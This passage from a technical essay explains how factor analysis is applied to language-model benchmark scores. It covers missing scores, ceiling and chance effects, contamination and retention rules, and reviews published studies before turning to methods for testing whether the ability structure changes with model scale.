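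The alternative is to estimate the missing scores. Ruan and colleagues had to estimate under 1% of their scores, which can hardly have affected their results. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Estimation is riskier when many scores are missing, because an estimate based on a model's other scores will tend to agree with them, making the tests look more correlated than they are.

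Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a method that needs no filling in, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of a full table. They assumed that each model $m$ has one capability $C_m$, that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

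A least-squares fit to the available scores then puts all the models on one scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark. But the method assumes a single dimension, so its success cannot show that there is only one. Evidence of other dimensions has to come from the differences between predicted and actual scores. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

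Sparse tables also make individual correlations unreliable. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as two mathematics tests) and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It required only five shared models per pair, and with exactly five, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98. Release dates also affect correlations. A benchmark with scores for models released from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with almost any other, because the oldest models do badly on everything and the newest do well.

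### Scores near chance or the ceiling

The curve in Ho and colleagues' equation flattens at both ends. With a slope of 2, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit more capable scores 88%, and a model two units more capable scores 98%. Near the ceiling, real differences in capability barely change the scores, so correlations with other tests fall. An analyst who compared small and large models on such a test could mistake this ceiling effect for ability differentiation.

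Guessing has the same effect on low scores. One of Ilić and Gignac's mathematics tests had 51 four-option questions, on which guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The median model scored 31%, so about half the sample was hard to distinguish from guessers. The test's reliability was only 0.74, compared with a median of 0.97 across all twelve tests.

The usual correction for guessing rescales a score $B$ so that chance level $c$ becomes zero:

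$$B' = \frac{B - c}{1 - c}$$

After correcting for chance, a score of 60% becomes 0.2 on a two-option test and 0.5 on a five-option one. This correction affects averages but leaves every correlation unchanged, since standardising cancels any subtraction and division applied to a whole column. To change the correlations, the analyst must also undo the curve, usually by taking the logit of the corrected score, $\ln[B'/(1-B')]$. Kearns builds the chance level into a logistic curve of this kind, with between 2 and 19 options per task. Models that score below chance have no logit, so the analyst must either drop them or raise their corrected scores to a small positive value, and should check that the results don't depend on that choice. Neither the chance correction nor the logit recovers information from a test that almost every model passed or failed, so the analyst should drop such tests.

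### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. When only one benchmark is contaminated, the contamination adds variation that no other benchmark shares, and that benchmark's loading falls. The effect is more misleading when the same developers' training data contain several of the benchmarks.

The three invented benchmarks from earlier had loadings of 0.9 for reasoning, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for coding. If some models had trained on both the reasoning and the mathematics questions, and this added half a unit of shared variance to each of those benchmarks, their correlation would rise from 0.72 to 0.81. Their correlations with coding would fall from 0.63 and 0.56 to 0.51 and 0.46. The same calculation would then give loadings of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.54, so the leaked benchmarks would look like much purer measures of general ability than the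 coding benchmark.

Factor analysis alone cannot detect this. The best protection is to include tests that are newer than the models, or that the test makers keep private, and check whether the loadings stay similar. Epoch AI's component analysis used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### How many factors to keep

Each principal component has a variance, called its eigenvalue. With standardised scores, the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so an eigenvalue of 1 equals the variance of one test. Kaiser's rule, the oldest for deciding how many components to keep, retains every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

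This cutoff tends to keep too many factors in small samples, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even in random data. Parallel analysis corrects for this by computing eigenvalues for many tables of random numbers of the same size as the real table. A factor is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. In Zhu's table of 96 rows and 12 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53 against a random threshold of 1.79, and the next was 0.91 against 1.57. Both rules therefore kept one factor.

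The rules for how many factors to keep give different answers when there are many tests and few models. Maimon and colleagues had 60 models and 44 tasks, and kept eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a target of explaining 85% of the variance. In purely random data of that shape, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3, and about 18 of the 44 would exceed Kaiser's cutoff of 1.

Fit indices measure how closely a model with a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. Two common indices are RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to the model's complexity (0.06 or less is conventionally good), and CFI, which measures improvement over a model with no correlations at all (0.95 or more is good). In a large sample, a single-factor model can fall short of these thresholds even when parallel analysis supports one factor.

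Suppose twelve tests each load 0.85 on one factor, which implies a correlation of 0.72 between every pair, but two of the tests are near-duplicates and correlate 0.95. The second eigenvalue is only 0.47, so both retention rules keep one factor. But the one-factor model underestimates the correlation between the near-duplicates by 0.23, which is more than ten standard errors in a sample of 591.

Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fit poorly, with 0.81 on an index similar to CFI. A two-factor model fit little better (0.87). They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and tests of knowledge and reading also load on a narrower factor uncorrelated with it. They also allowed extra correlations within three pairs of similar tests. The final model fit well on CFI (0.98) but not on RMSEA (0.089). They made some of these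 changes after seeing where simpler models failed, so the good fit is partly a result of trying several models.

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures on repeated samples of individual questions. They also measured how well each fitted structure predicted held-out answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
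| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Five of the six structures pass on RMSEA, and all six fail on CFI. Hardy and colleagues point out that the usual RMSEA cutoff comes from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 tests, and may not suit a table of thousands. The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations best but predicted held-out answers little better than chance, which is a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues preferred the plain bifactor model.

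Other rules weigh fit against the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues used one called the Hull method and found three factors. In Zhu's data, the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each added parameter, selected four factors, while parallel analysis found one. Adding a factor improves the criterion whenever the gain in fit outweighs the penalty, even if the factor explains little variance.

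The number of factors often matters less than it seems for a capability score, provided the analyst takes the score from a one-factor model, a bifactor model or the first component. The first factor of a rotated solution is different because rotation redistributes the loadings to make each factor easier to interpret, which can break up the general factor. In Zhu's test, the first of three rotated factors alone explained 11% of the variance in new models' scores on four work-related benchmarks, while a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%.

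### What the main studies found

The studies from before 2025 are now history. Burnell and colleagues' sample, for example, consisted of models such as GPT-3 and its early successors.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (history) | 29, base and tuned | 27 | Factor analysis, Hull method | 3, correlated | 82% by all three (33%, 31%, 17%) |
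| Ilić and Gignac (history) | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues (history) | 77, base only | 8 | Principal components | 3 used | Nearly 80% by the first, about 97% by three |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60, tuned only | 44 | Factor analysis, Kaiser's rule and 85% target | 8 | About 85% by all eight |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
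| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Created since 2023 | Principal components, parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second | About half by the first |
| Zhu | 96 complete rows | 12 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 | 79.4% by the first component |

Epoch AI's second component, the most interesting of the small ones, gives positive weight to benchmarks on which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI reads this as weak evidence that benchmarks rise together because developers pay to improve all of them, with limited spillover from one skill to another. Ho and colleagues' prediction errors fit that reading, but they come from much the same collection of scores,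 so they are hardly separate evidence.

### Why the counts differ

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another. Comprehension correlates 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlates 0.22 with language modelling. If we treat the factors as tests and apply the one-factor equation, comprehension has a squared loading of 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1. Reasoning loads 0.51 and language modelling 0.43. The data are thus compatible with a general factor nearly identical to comprehension, although with only 29 models all three correlations are very uncertain.

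The breadth of the tests explains much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of raw next-word prediction, which defined a factor that could not have appeared in the other studies. Maimon and colleagues' 44 tasks ranged from grammar and summarisation to medical questions and toxic comments. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks were all standard measures of how capable a model is, and every one loaded above 0.76 on the single factor.

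The size of the general factor also depends on the mix of models, and a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models will have a large one on almost any tests. Epoch AI's figures may illustrate this. The first component in its component analysis has half the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 if the scores were standardised. The median in its table of correlations is much higher, at 0.73. The component analysis covered only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, which probably narrowed the range of ability. It also used a different kind of correlation and filled in missing scores, which may explain part of the gap.

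The result also depends on the retention rule, which decides how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues defend their eight factors with stability checks. When they left out a random 30% of the models, all eight reappeared with little change, and leaving out single tasks changed them even less. This shows that the factors do not depend on a few models or tasks, but not that eight is the right number. Some factors are also weakly defined. The strongest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is only 0.38. The comparison with human preferences is mixed too. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The equivalent score from principal components correlated 0.28, but a plain average of the task scores correlated about 0.86.

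Percentages of variance are even harder to compare than counts, because studies divide by different totals. Zhu's first component explains 79.4% of all the variance in the twelve benchmarks. Zhu's headline figure, 74.5%, is the first factor's share of the variance that three factors explain together. The same factor explains 65% of all the variance. The headline figure is also unstable, rising to 90.2% when Zhu kept one row per base model and to 94.5% with rank correlations. This is partly because the three-factor solution split the general variance between its first two factors. The second factor's squared loadings add up to 2.34, although the second component's eigenvalue is only 0.91. A first factor aligned with the greatest shared variance would have had a share above 80%.

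Average correlations are easier to compare. They were 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' study, 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's, and 0.79 in Zhu's, which used rank correlations. All three are higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac cite for human ability tests. One reason is that language models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes their scores very reliable. Among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63.

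### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Of these studies, Zhu's is the most careful about fixing its hypotheses in advance. It examined four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work: GDPval, in which judges compare models' output on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, in which models work in a computer's command line; and two tests from the τ-bench family, in which models use software tools to complete tasks such as banking requests. Buyers and regulators look at such scores, so it matters whether the scores add anything to a general ranking.

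Zhu correctly predicted that the first factor would hold more than half of the common variance and that it would follow release date. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 Zhu had specified, but the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data could not settle whether the drop reaches 15 points.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. After the adjustment for date, parallel analysis still kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same factor (0.50 to 1.01). But so did two benchmarks that Zhu had not classed as economic, AA-Omniscience (0.69) and a second, harder Terminal-Bench test (0.82). The factor looks more like a mixture of agentic work and reliable knowledge than a measure of economic usefulness.

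Finally, Zhu tested whether three factors predict scores on economic benchmarks better than a plain average does. Zhu removed one economic benchmark, divided the models into five groups, and estimated the factors from the other eleven benchmarks using four of the groups. A regression on those factors then predicted the removed scores in the fifth group. Zhu repeated this for every group and every economic benchmark, and compared the errors with those from a plain average of the eleven. The average explained 77.1% of the variance and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain was small but statistically significant overall and for three of the four economic benchmarks.

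One test found a single dimension, and the other found that extra dimensions help. Zhu attributes the difference to the tests' thresholds. With 96 rows, a second factor needs an eigenvalue above 1.57 to stand out from noise, but a factor well below that can still improve prediction by a small, detectable amount. The result is still weak evidence about economic benchmarks in particular. The three factors improved predictions slightly more, on average, for the other eight benchmarks than for the economic ones, and their advantage disappeared when Zhu replaced linear regression with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. Zhu also removed only one benchmark at a time, so the remaining economic benchmarks may have supplied part of the gain.

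## Testing whether the factor structure changes with scale

A general factor can explain most of the variance across a whole collection of models and still explain a smaller share among the largest ones. The obvious test is to compare how strongly benchmarks correlate in small models and in large ones. But correlations can also fall for reasons unrelated to how abilities are organised, and most of the effort in a good test goes into ruling those reasons out.

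### Four ways for correlations to fall

The standardised loadings in the earlier examples are correlations, so they depend on how much the models in a group differ. An unstandardised loading is how much a score rises when general ability rises by one unit, using the same units in every group.

Suppose that, among small models, general ability has a variance of 1 and the three invented benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics and coding have unstandardised loadings on it of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each row below changes only one thing among the large models.

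| Among large models | Reasoning–mathematics | Reasoning–coding | Mathematics–coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Weaker loading: coding falls from 0.7 to 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Reordered loadings: reasoning and coding swap loadings and remainders | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Additional factor: adds 0.5 to the variance of coding | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
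| Narrower spread: general ability has a variance of 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Weaker loadings, reordered loadings and additional factors are changes of structure because they alter how scores depend on abilities. A narrower spread in general ability does not change the structure, since every benchmark responds to general ability as before and the models only differ less. Yet the narrower spread lowers the average correlation more than anything else in the table, while reordering the loadings leaves it unchanged. An analyst who looks only at the average could therefore mistake a narrower spread for a change of structure and miss a reordering.

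An additional factor is also easy to miss if only one benchmark depends on it, because it then looks like noise. With two coding benchmarks, the factor would show up clearly, because their correlation with each other would rise from 0.49 to 0.66 while their correlations with reasoning and mathematics fell.

### Range restriction

The narrower spread is the range restriction that troubled the human studies. For two tests with the same unstandardised loading $\lambda$ and remainder variance $\theta$, in a group whose general ability has variance $\phi$, the correlation is

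$$r = \frac{\lambda^2 \phi}{\lambda^2 \phi + \theta}$$

If two tests each load 0.9 on general ability, each has a remainder variance of 0.19. In the full sample, the variance of general ability, $\phi$, is 1 and the tests correlate at 0.81. In a band of models with a quarter of that variance, each test's shared variance falls to 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025 while the remainder stays at 0.19. The correlation therefore drops to 0.2025/0.3925, or about 0.52, even though the unstandardised loadings are still 0.9.

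Sorting models by size also restricts their range of ability, because size and ability are correlated. Kearns found that parameter count accounted for 47% of the variance in the largest factor on one leaderboard. If we apply that figure to general ability and split a normal distribution of log size at its median, each half keeps about 36% of the variance in log size and 70% of the variance in ability. The correlation of 0.81 then falls to 0.75 in both halves. Large models therefore have to be compared with small models that are equally spread out, rather than with the whole sample, which will nearly always have higher correlations.

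### Ceilings, floors and test difficulty

Even if ability is equally spread in both groups, correlations can differ because the tests measure one group more precisely. For example, two benchmarks of 250 questions might measure only general ability, apart from luck with individual questions. Scores on both follow the S-shaped curve from earlier, with a slope of 2. The small models' average ability matches the benchmarks' difficulty, so they average 50%, while the large models are two units more capable and average about 98%. If general ability has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, the two benchmarks correlate at about 0.95 among the small models and 0.69 among the large ones.

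This pattern resembles ability differentiation but is only the ceiling effect described earlier. The large models differ in ability as much as the small ones do, but nearly all of them score between 95% and 100%, where a few lucky answers can change their ranking. Converting the scores to logits would straighten the curve relating ability to score, but it would also magnify the effect of lucky answers near the top.

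Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the “Law of Diminishing Returns”*, suspected that much of the human evidence had this flaw. They thought standard intelligence tests were too easy for able people, just as moderate weights are no good for ranking strong weightlifters. They predicted that the pattern would reverse with harder tests.

In one study, 25 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring boys aged about 15 did two tasks at once, such as finding hidden figures while listening for a changed note. The researchers then analysed scores on two such double tasks together with a school aptitude score. The first component explained 67% of the variance in the high group and 37% in the low group. With three measures, it would explain at least 33% even if they were unrelated. In a second study, the researchers used four tests of perceptual speed, which are easy for everybody and separate people only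 because time is limited. The first component explained about 60% of the variance in 28 high scorers and 58% in 29 low scorers.

The groups are tiny, and the difference between the two sets of correlations in the first study was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The study's warning about method still applies directly to language models. Old benchmarks that large models have nearly solved will make abilities appear to differentiate with scale, and new ones on which small models can only guess will have the opposite effect. With results for single questions, an analyst can score the easy and hard questions separately and run the analysis on each set. If a change reverses between the two runs, it comes from the difficulty of the questions.

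### Splitting the sample

The simplest test divides the models at some level of compute, which the analyst should fix before seeing the results, and calculates the correlations in each group. To compare a correlation $r_1$ from $n_1$ small models with $r_2$ from $n_2$ large ones, the analyst first applies Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling error nearly independent of the size of the correlation:

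$$Z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1-3} + \dfrac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. This threshold doesn't suit averages over many pairs of benchmarks, because the pairs share models and benchmarks. Resampling whole model families gives a usable estimate of the error in those averages.

Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, used a simulation to demonstrate another weakness of the split, besides range restriction and ceilings. They simulated 10,000 people whose general ability had the same effect at every level, and gave each of them 15 test scores. They then multiplied all of a person's scores by a single number between 0 and 1, which represented a disturbance (illness, low motivation or confusion about the language). They sorted the people into bands by one test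 and computed the first component of the other 14. The component explained less variance in the higher bands, as Spearman's law predicts. This pattern appeared whichever shape of distribution they gave the disturbance, and disappeared when there was no disturbance.

This happens because a bad day lowers all of a person's scores at once. The low bands contain many people who had a bad day, and differences in how bad it was make their different scores correlate.

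Language models are also subject to disturbances that lower all their scores, such as a wrong prompt template, an output limit that cuts answers short or a badly compressed copy. These problems are probably more common in small models from hobbyists than in large ones from well-funded laboratories. Sorjonen and Melin add that, in people, the disturbance might itself be a deficit in some general mental process, in which case the differentiation would be real. That is hard to settle for people, but with a language model the analyst can correct the template and run the test again.

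### Multi-group factor analysis

Instead of comparing correlations, multi-group factor analysis compares the equations that produce them. For benchmark $j$ in group $k$,

$$x_{jk} = \tau_{jk} + \lambda_{jk}\, g + e_{jk}$$

where the intercept $\tau_{jk}$ is the score expected from a model whose general ability is zero on the common scale. Measurement invariance means that these equations are the same in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition, due to the psychometrician William Meredith: among test-takers with the same value of the underlying trait, the distribution of scores must not depend on the group.

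Psychometricians test this in steps, each adding a restriction to the one before.

| Level | What has to be equal across groups | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks load on which factors | An additional or different factor in one group |
| Metric | The unstandardised loadings as well | Weaker or reordered loadings |
| Strong | The intercepts as well | A benchmark that is easier for one group than its general ability predicts |
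| Strict | The remainder variances as well | More noise, or more benchmark-specific skill, in one group |

At each step the analyst fits the model with and without the new restriction and checks whether the restriction worsens the fit by more than chance would allow. In very large samples even trivial differences are statistically significant, so many analysts also require the CFI to drop by more than 0.01 before rejecting the restriction. If the groups pass the metric step but general ability varies less among the large models, range restriction explains the lower correlations.

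Sühr and colleagues argue against assuming invariance between language models. MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so fine-tuning a model on legal material will raise its average MMLU score, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen. If most of the models in one group had received such training, a multi-group analysis would show a higher MMLU intercept for that group.

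The analyst must standardise each benchmark once, over all the models, not separately within each group. Standardising within groups gives every benchmark a variance of 1 in each group, so the unstandardised loadings can no longer be compared across groups.

Researchers also cannot tell from the scores, however much data they have, whether all loadings have weakened in proportion or the models differ less in general ability. The equations imply that two benchmarks have a covariance (a correlation before standardisation) of $\lambda_{1k}\lambda_{2k}\phi_k$. In the range-restriction example, cutting the variance of general ability to a quarter reduced this covariance from 0.81 to 0.2025. Halving both loadings and leaving the variance alone would have reduced it by the same amount.

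The method can therefore detect only changes in the loadings relative to one another. To detect a uniform weakening as well, the analyst has to pick an anchor, a benchmark that plausibly works equally well in both groups, fix its loading at the same value in each, and compare the other loadings against it. The conclusion is only as reliable as the anchor, so the analysis is worth repeating with a different one.

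### Loadings that vary with scale

Groups also waste information, since a model just above the cut counts the same as one a thousand times larger. Moderated factor analysis lets the loading change continuously. If $s$ is the logarithm (to base 10) of a model's training compute, measured from some reference point, then

$$x_j = \tau_j + d_j s + (a_j + b_j s)\, g + e_j$$

The term $d_j s$ accounts for the ordinary improvement in scores as compute grows, so $g$ is a model's ability relative to others with the same compute. The coefficient of interest is $b_j$, the change in a benchmark's loading for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose two benchmarks both have $a_j = 0.9$ at a reference point of 10²⁴ training operations and $b_j = -0.1$. At 10²⁶ operations, their loadings are 0.7. If the remainder variance stays at 0.19, their correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.72.

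The method assumes that loadings change linearly, and it cannot distinguish a proportional drop in all of them from a narrower spread of ability. Its results also depend heavily on how the scores are distributed. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (SLODR is Spearman's law of diminishing returns), Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) tested the method on simulated test-takers. They used a general-ability score in place of scale and let the loadings on narrower factors, the residual variances, or both change with that score.

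Only one of the simulations contained real differentiation. Another stretched the lower half of the score scale and squeezed the upper half, as happens when a test has too many easy questions. A third removed the most able test-takers and then reshaped the remaining scores into a bell curve, a routine step in psychology. The table gives the range of estimates across four tests.

| Simulation | Loadings, varied alone | Loadings, varied with remainders | Remainders, varied with loadings |
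|---|---|---|---|
| Real differentiation | −0.018 to −0.031 | −0.046 to −0.061 | 0.067 to 0.075 |
| Too many easy questions | −0.018 to −0.046 | 0.001 to 0.042 | −0.108 to −0.128 |
| Ablest removed, scores reshaped | −0.050 to −0.062 | −0.084 to −0.103 | 0.094 to 0.113 |

When only the loadings could vary with ability, all three simulations appeared to show differentiation, and the one with genuine differentiation showed the least. Letting the residual variances vary too distinguished the simulation with too many easy questions, because its residual variances shrank with ability instead of growing. It did not distinguish the simulation with missing high scorers, which showed the same pattern as genuine differentiation, but more strongly.

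Korneev and colleagues also analysed the scores of 11,335 military school recruits. Reshaping the scores reduced the apparent fall in loadings by 37% to 78%, depending on the test. The researchers doubt that classical methods can separate real differentiation from selective sampling, and are more hopeful about item response theory, which models the difficulty of each question.

Leaderboards are also selective samples, since developers tend not to publish their failures. It seems wise to let the remainders vary, to report results for both raw and logit scores, and to distrust any $b_j$ that changes sign between the two.

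### A squared general-factor term

Tucker-Drob and Bardach and colleagues let the line relating each test to general ability bend, by adding a squared term:

$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + q_j\, g^2 + e_j$$

The slope of the score on test $j$ with respect to general ability $g$ is then $\lambda_j + 2 q_j g$, so a negative $q_j$ means that the slope falls as ability rises. For fifth-grade mathematics, Bardach and colleagues estimated $\lambda_j$ at 0.843 and $q_j$ at −0.120. The slope is therefore 0.843 + 0.240 = 1.08 at one standard deviation below average ability and 0.843 − 0.240 = 0.60 at one standard deviation above.

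A ceiling effect bends the line in the same direction, and a floor effect bends it in the opposite direction. The only two significantly positive squared terms in their study were for reading and for repeating numbers backwards, both at the start of kindergarten. Many five-year-olds can barely do either, so a floor effect seems a more likely explanation than a law of increasing returns.

Disturbance can also make this method find differentiation that isn't there. Sorjonen and Melin checked their simulated data against three modern criteria for differentiation: curved loadings, remainders that grow with ability, and a general factor with a long tail of low values. When a few simulated people performed far below their true level and most performed close to it, the data met all three criteria in 81% of 1,000 runs. With no disturbance, or with disturbance of other shapes, no run met all three.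 A few models with broken settings among many that ran properly would cause the kind of disturbance that led to these false positives.

### Locally weighted models

Both a straight line and a curve impose a shape on the change. Locally weighted factor models, which psychologists call local structural equation models, impose almost none. The analyst picks a level of compute $s_0$, gives each model $i$ a weight that falls with its distance from that level,

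$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s_i - s_0)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

and fits an ordinary factor model to the weighted scores. Moving $s_0$ along the range and refitting produces a curve for each loading. This can reveal a loading that falls and then levels off, which would fit a central deficit, or one that drops suddenly at a particular size.

Fitting locally reduces the effective sample size. With 200 models spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute and a bandwidth $h$ of half an order, each fit has an effective sample of about 89 models in the middle of the range and about 44 at the ends, where a change with scale should be easiest to see. Neighbouring fits also share most of their models, so the curve will look smooth and convincing even when it is noise.

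### Separating scale from release date and ability

All of these methods will blame scale for anything that goes along with it. Larger models tend to be newer and more capable, and newer models have had more exposure to published benchmarks. In principle one equation can hold all three influences:

$$x_j = \tau_j + (a_j + b_j s + h_j t + q_j g)\, g + e_j$$

Here $t$ is the release date, and $g$ is the model's total ability, including whatever compute and date contribute to it. A negative $b_j$ means the loading falls with scale among equally capable models of the same date, and a negative $q_j$ means it falls with ability among models of the same scale and date.

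The estimates become less precise as scale correlates more strongly with the other two influences. If its correlation with the two together is 0.9, the standard error of $b_j$ is 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated, and the analyst needs more than five times as many models to compensate. It is easier to choose models that weaken the correlation. Developers often release several sizes of a model at once, which holds the date and much of the training recipe constant. Recent small models that match old large ones help to separate ability from scale. The analyst should match them on a benchmark left out of the factor analysis, because matching on the average of the analysed benchmarks lowers the correlations among those benchmarks.

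Developers of the strongest commercial models usually keep size and training compute secret, so an analysis of scale has to rely on open models or outsiders' estimates. Capability scores are available for nearly every model, but a study that uses them in place of scale tests only ability differentiation.

### Is the general factor only size?

Kearns's structured capabilities model is an attempt to take size out of the general factor. It keeps the ordinary factor equation but adds a second one, in which each factor depends on the model's parameter count $n$:

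$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k$$

The coefficient $w_k$ is the effect of size on factor $k$, and $u_k$ is the ability that size does not explain. Kearns fitted this equation with five factors to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, after correcting the scores for guessing and taking logits.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size rather than a real ability, and that the general ability Ilić and Gignac found is probably also a proxy for size.

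Adding model size did little to break up the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted the logit scores without the size equation, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, practically the same as with it. The dominant factor broke up because the logit transform straightened the curves. Kearns also let the five factors correlate with one another, and a general factor can remain in those correlations even when no single factor looks dominant.

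A more direct check is to remove the part of each score that size predicts. When Kearns did this, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the total variance) to 9.34 (49%). Size accounts for some of the general factor, but most of it remains. Release date, which Kearns did not control for, could explain part of the rest.

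The structured model predicted scores somewhat better on a puzzle set not used to fit it. Its average squared error on the highest-scoring models was 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single puzzle set.

The three large factors respond differently to model size, which is more relevant to structural change. The factor behind counting objects and reading simple tables rises first as models grow. The factor behind sarcasm and formal fallacies rises later, and the factor behind keeping track of shuffled objects is mostly present in the largest models. If an analyst split this sample by size, the abilities that distinguish small models from one another would therefore differ from those that distinguish large models, and the analyst might report that the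 factor structure had changed. But the order in which the factors rise also seems to follow the difficulty of the tests, and tests of similar difficulty can form a factor merely because they reach their floors and ceilings together.

### A scaling law with several skills

Scaling laws are equations that predict performance from a model's size and the amount of data it trained on. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, combined one with a factor model. For skill $k$ of a model in family $l$, with $s$ parameters and $t$ training tokens (the word fragments that models read),

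$$\theta_k = \alpha_{lk} + \beta_{k1} \log s + \beta_{k2} \log t + \beta_{k3} \log s \log t$$

The family effect $\alpha_{lk}$ stands for everything that models in a family share, such as architecture and training recipe. The score on each benchmark depends on the skills through fixed loadings and an S-shaped curve that starts at chance level.

They fitted this to 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 168 models from 75 families in one version and 216 models from 146 families in the other. Four skills gave a good balance of fit and simplicity. They named each skill after a benchmark that they assumed measures only that skill.

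| Skill | Effect of log parameters | Effect of log training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Mathematical ability depends more on the amount of training data, while common sense depends more on model size. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have different ability profiles, which is a good reason to record parameters and tokens separately instead of combining them into one measure of scale.

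The correlation between skills also depends on how widely the models in the sample vary in size, which is another case of range restriction. Suppose that the family effects on mathematics and common sense each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3, and that all the models were trained on the same amount of data. If log size has a standard deviation of 1.5, the coefficients in the table imply that the two skills correlate at about 0.58 (ignoring the small combined term). If the standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation is about 0.35.

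Cai and colleagues fitted the same loadings to models of every size, so they assumed, without testing, that the factor structure does not change with scale. Their predictions are a weak indirect test of this assumption. They withheld six models, including the 70- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and predicted their scores from a fit that included smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual scores. A sharp change in loadings between small and large models should have caused more misses, though the intervals for two of the benchmarks were wide enough to hide such a change. A direct test would be to replace each fixed loading with $a_j + b_j \log s$ and check whether the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters.

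### How many models a test needs

Fisher's transformation also gives the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two correlations at the two-sided 5% level, each group needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}\right)^2 + 3$$

For correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the transformed values are 1.099 and 0.693. Detecting this difference of 0.405 requires about 99 independent models per group, and smaller differences require far more.

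| Correlations to tell apart | Independent models per group |
|---|---|
| 0.81 and 0.52 (the range-restriction example) | 55 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 99 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 297 |
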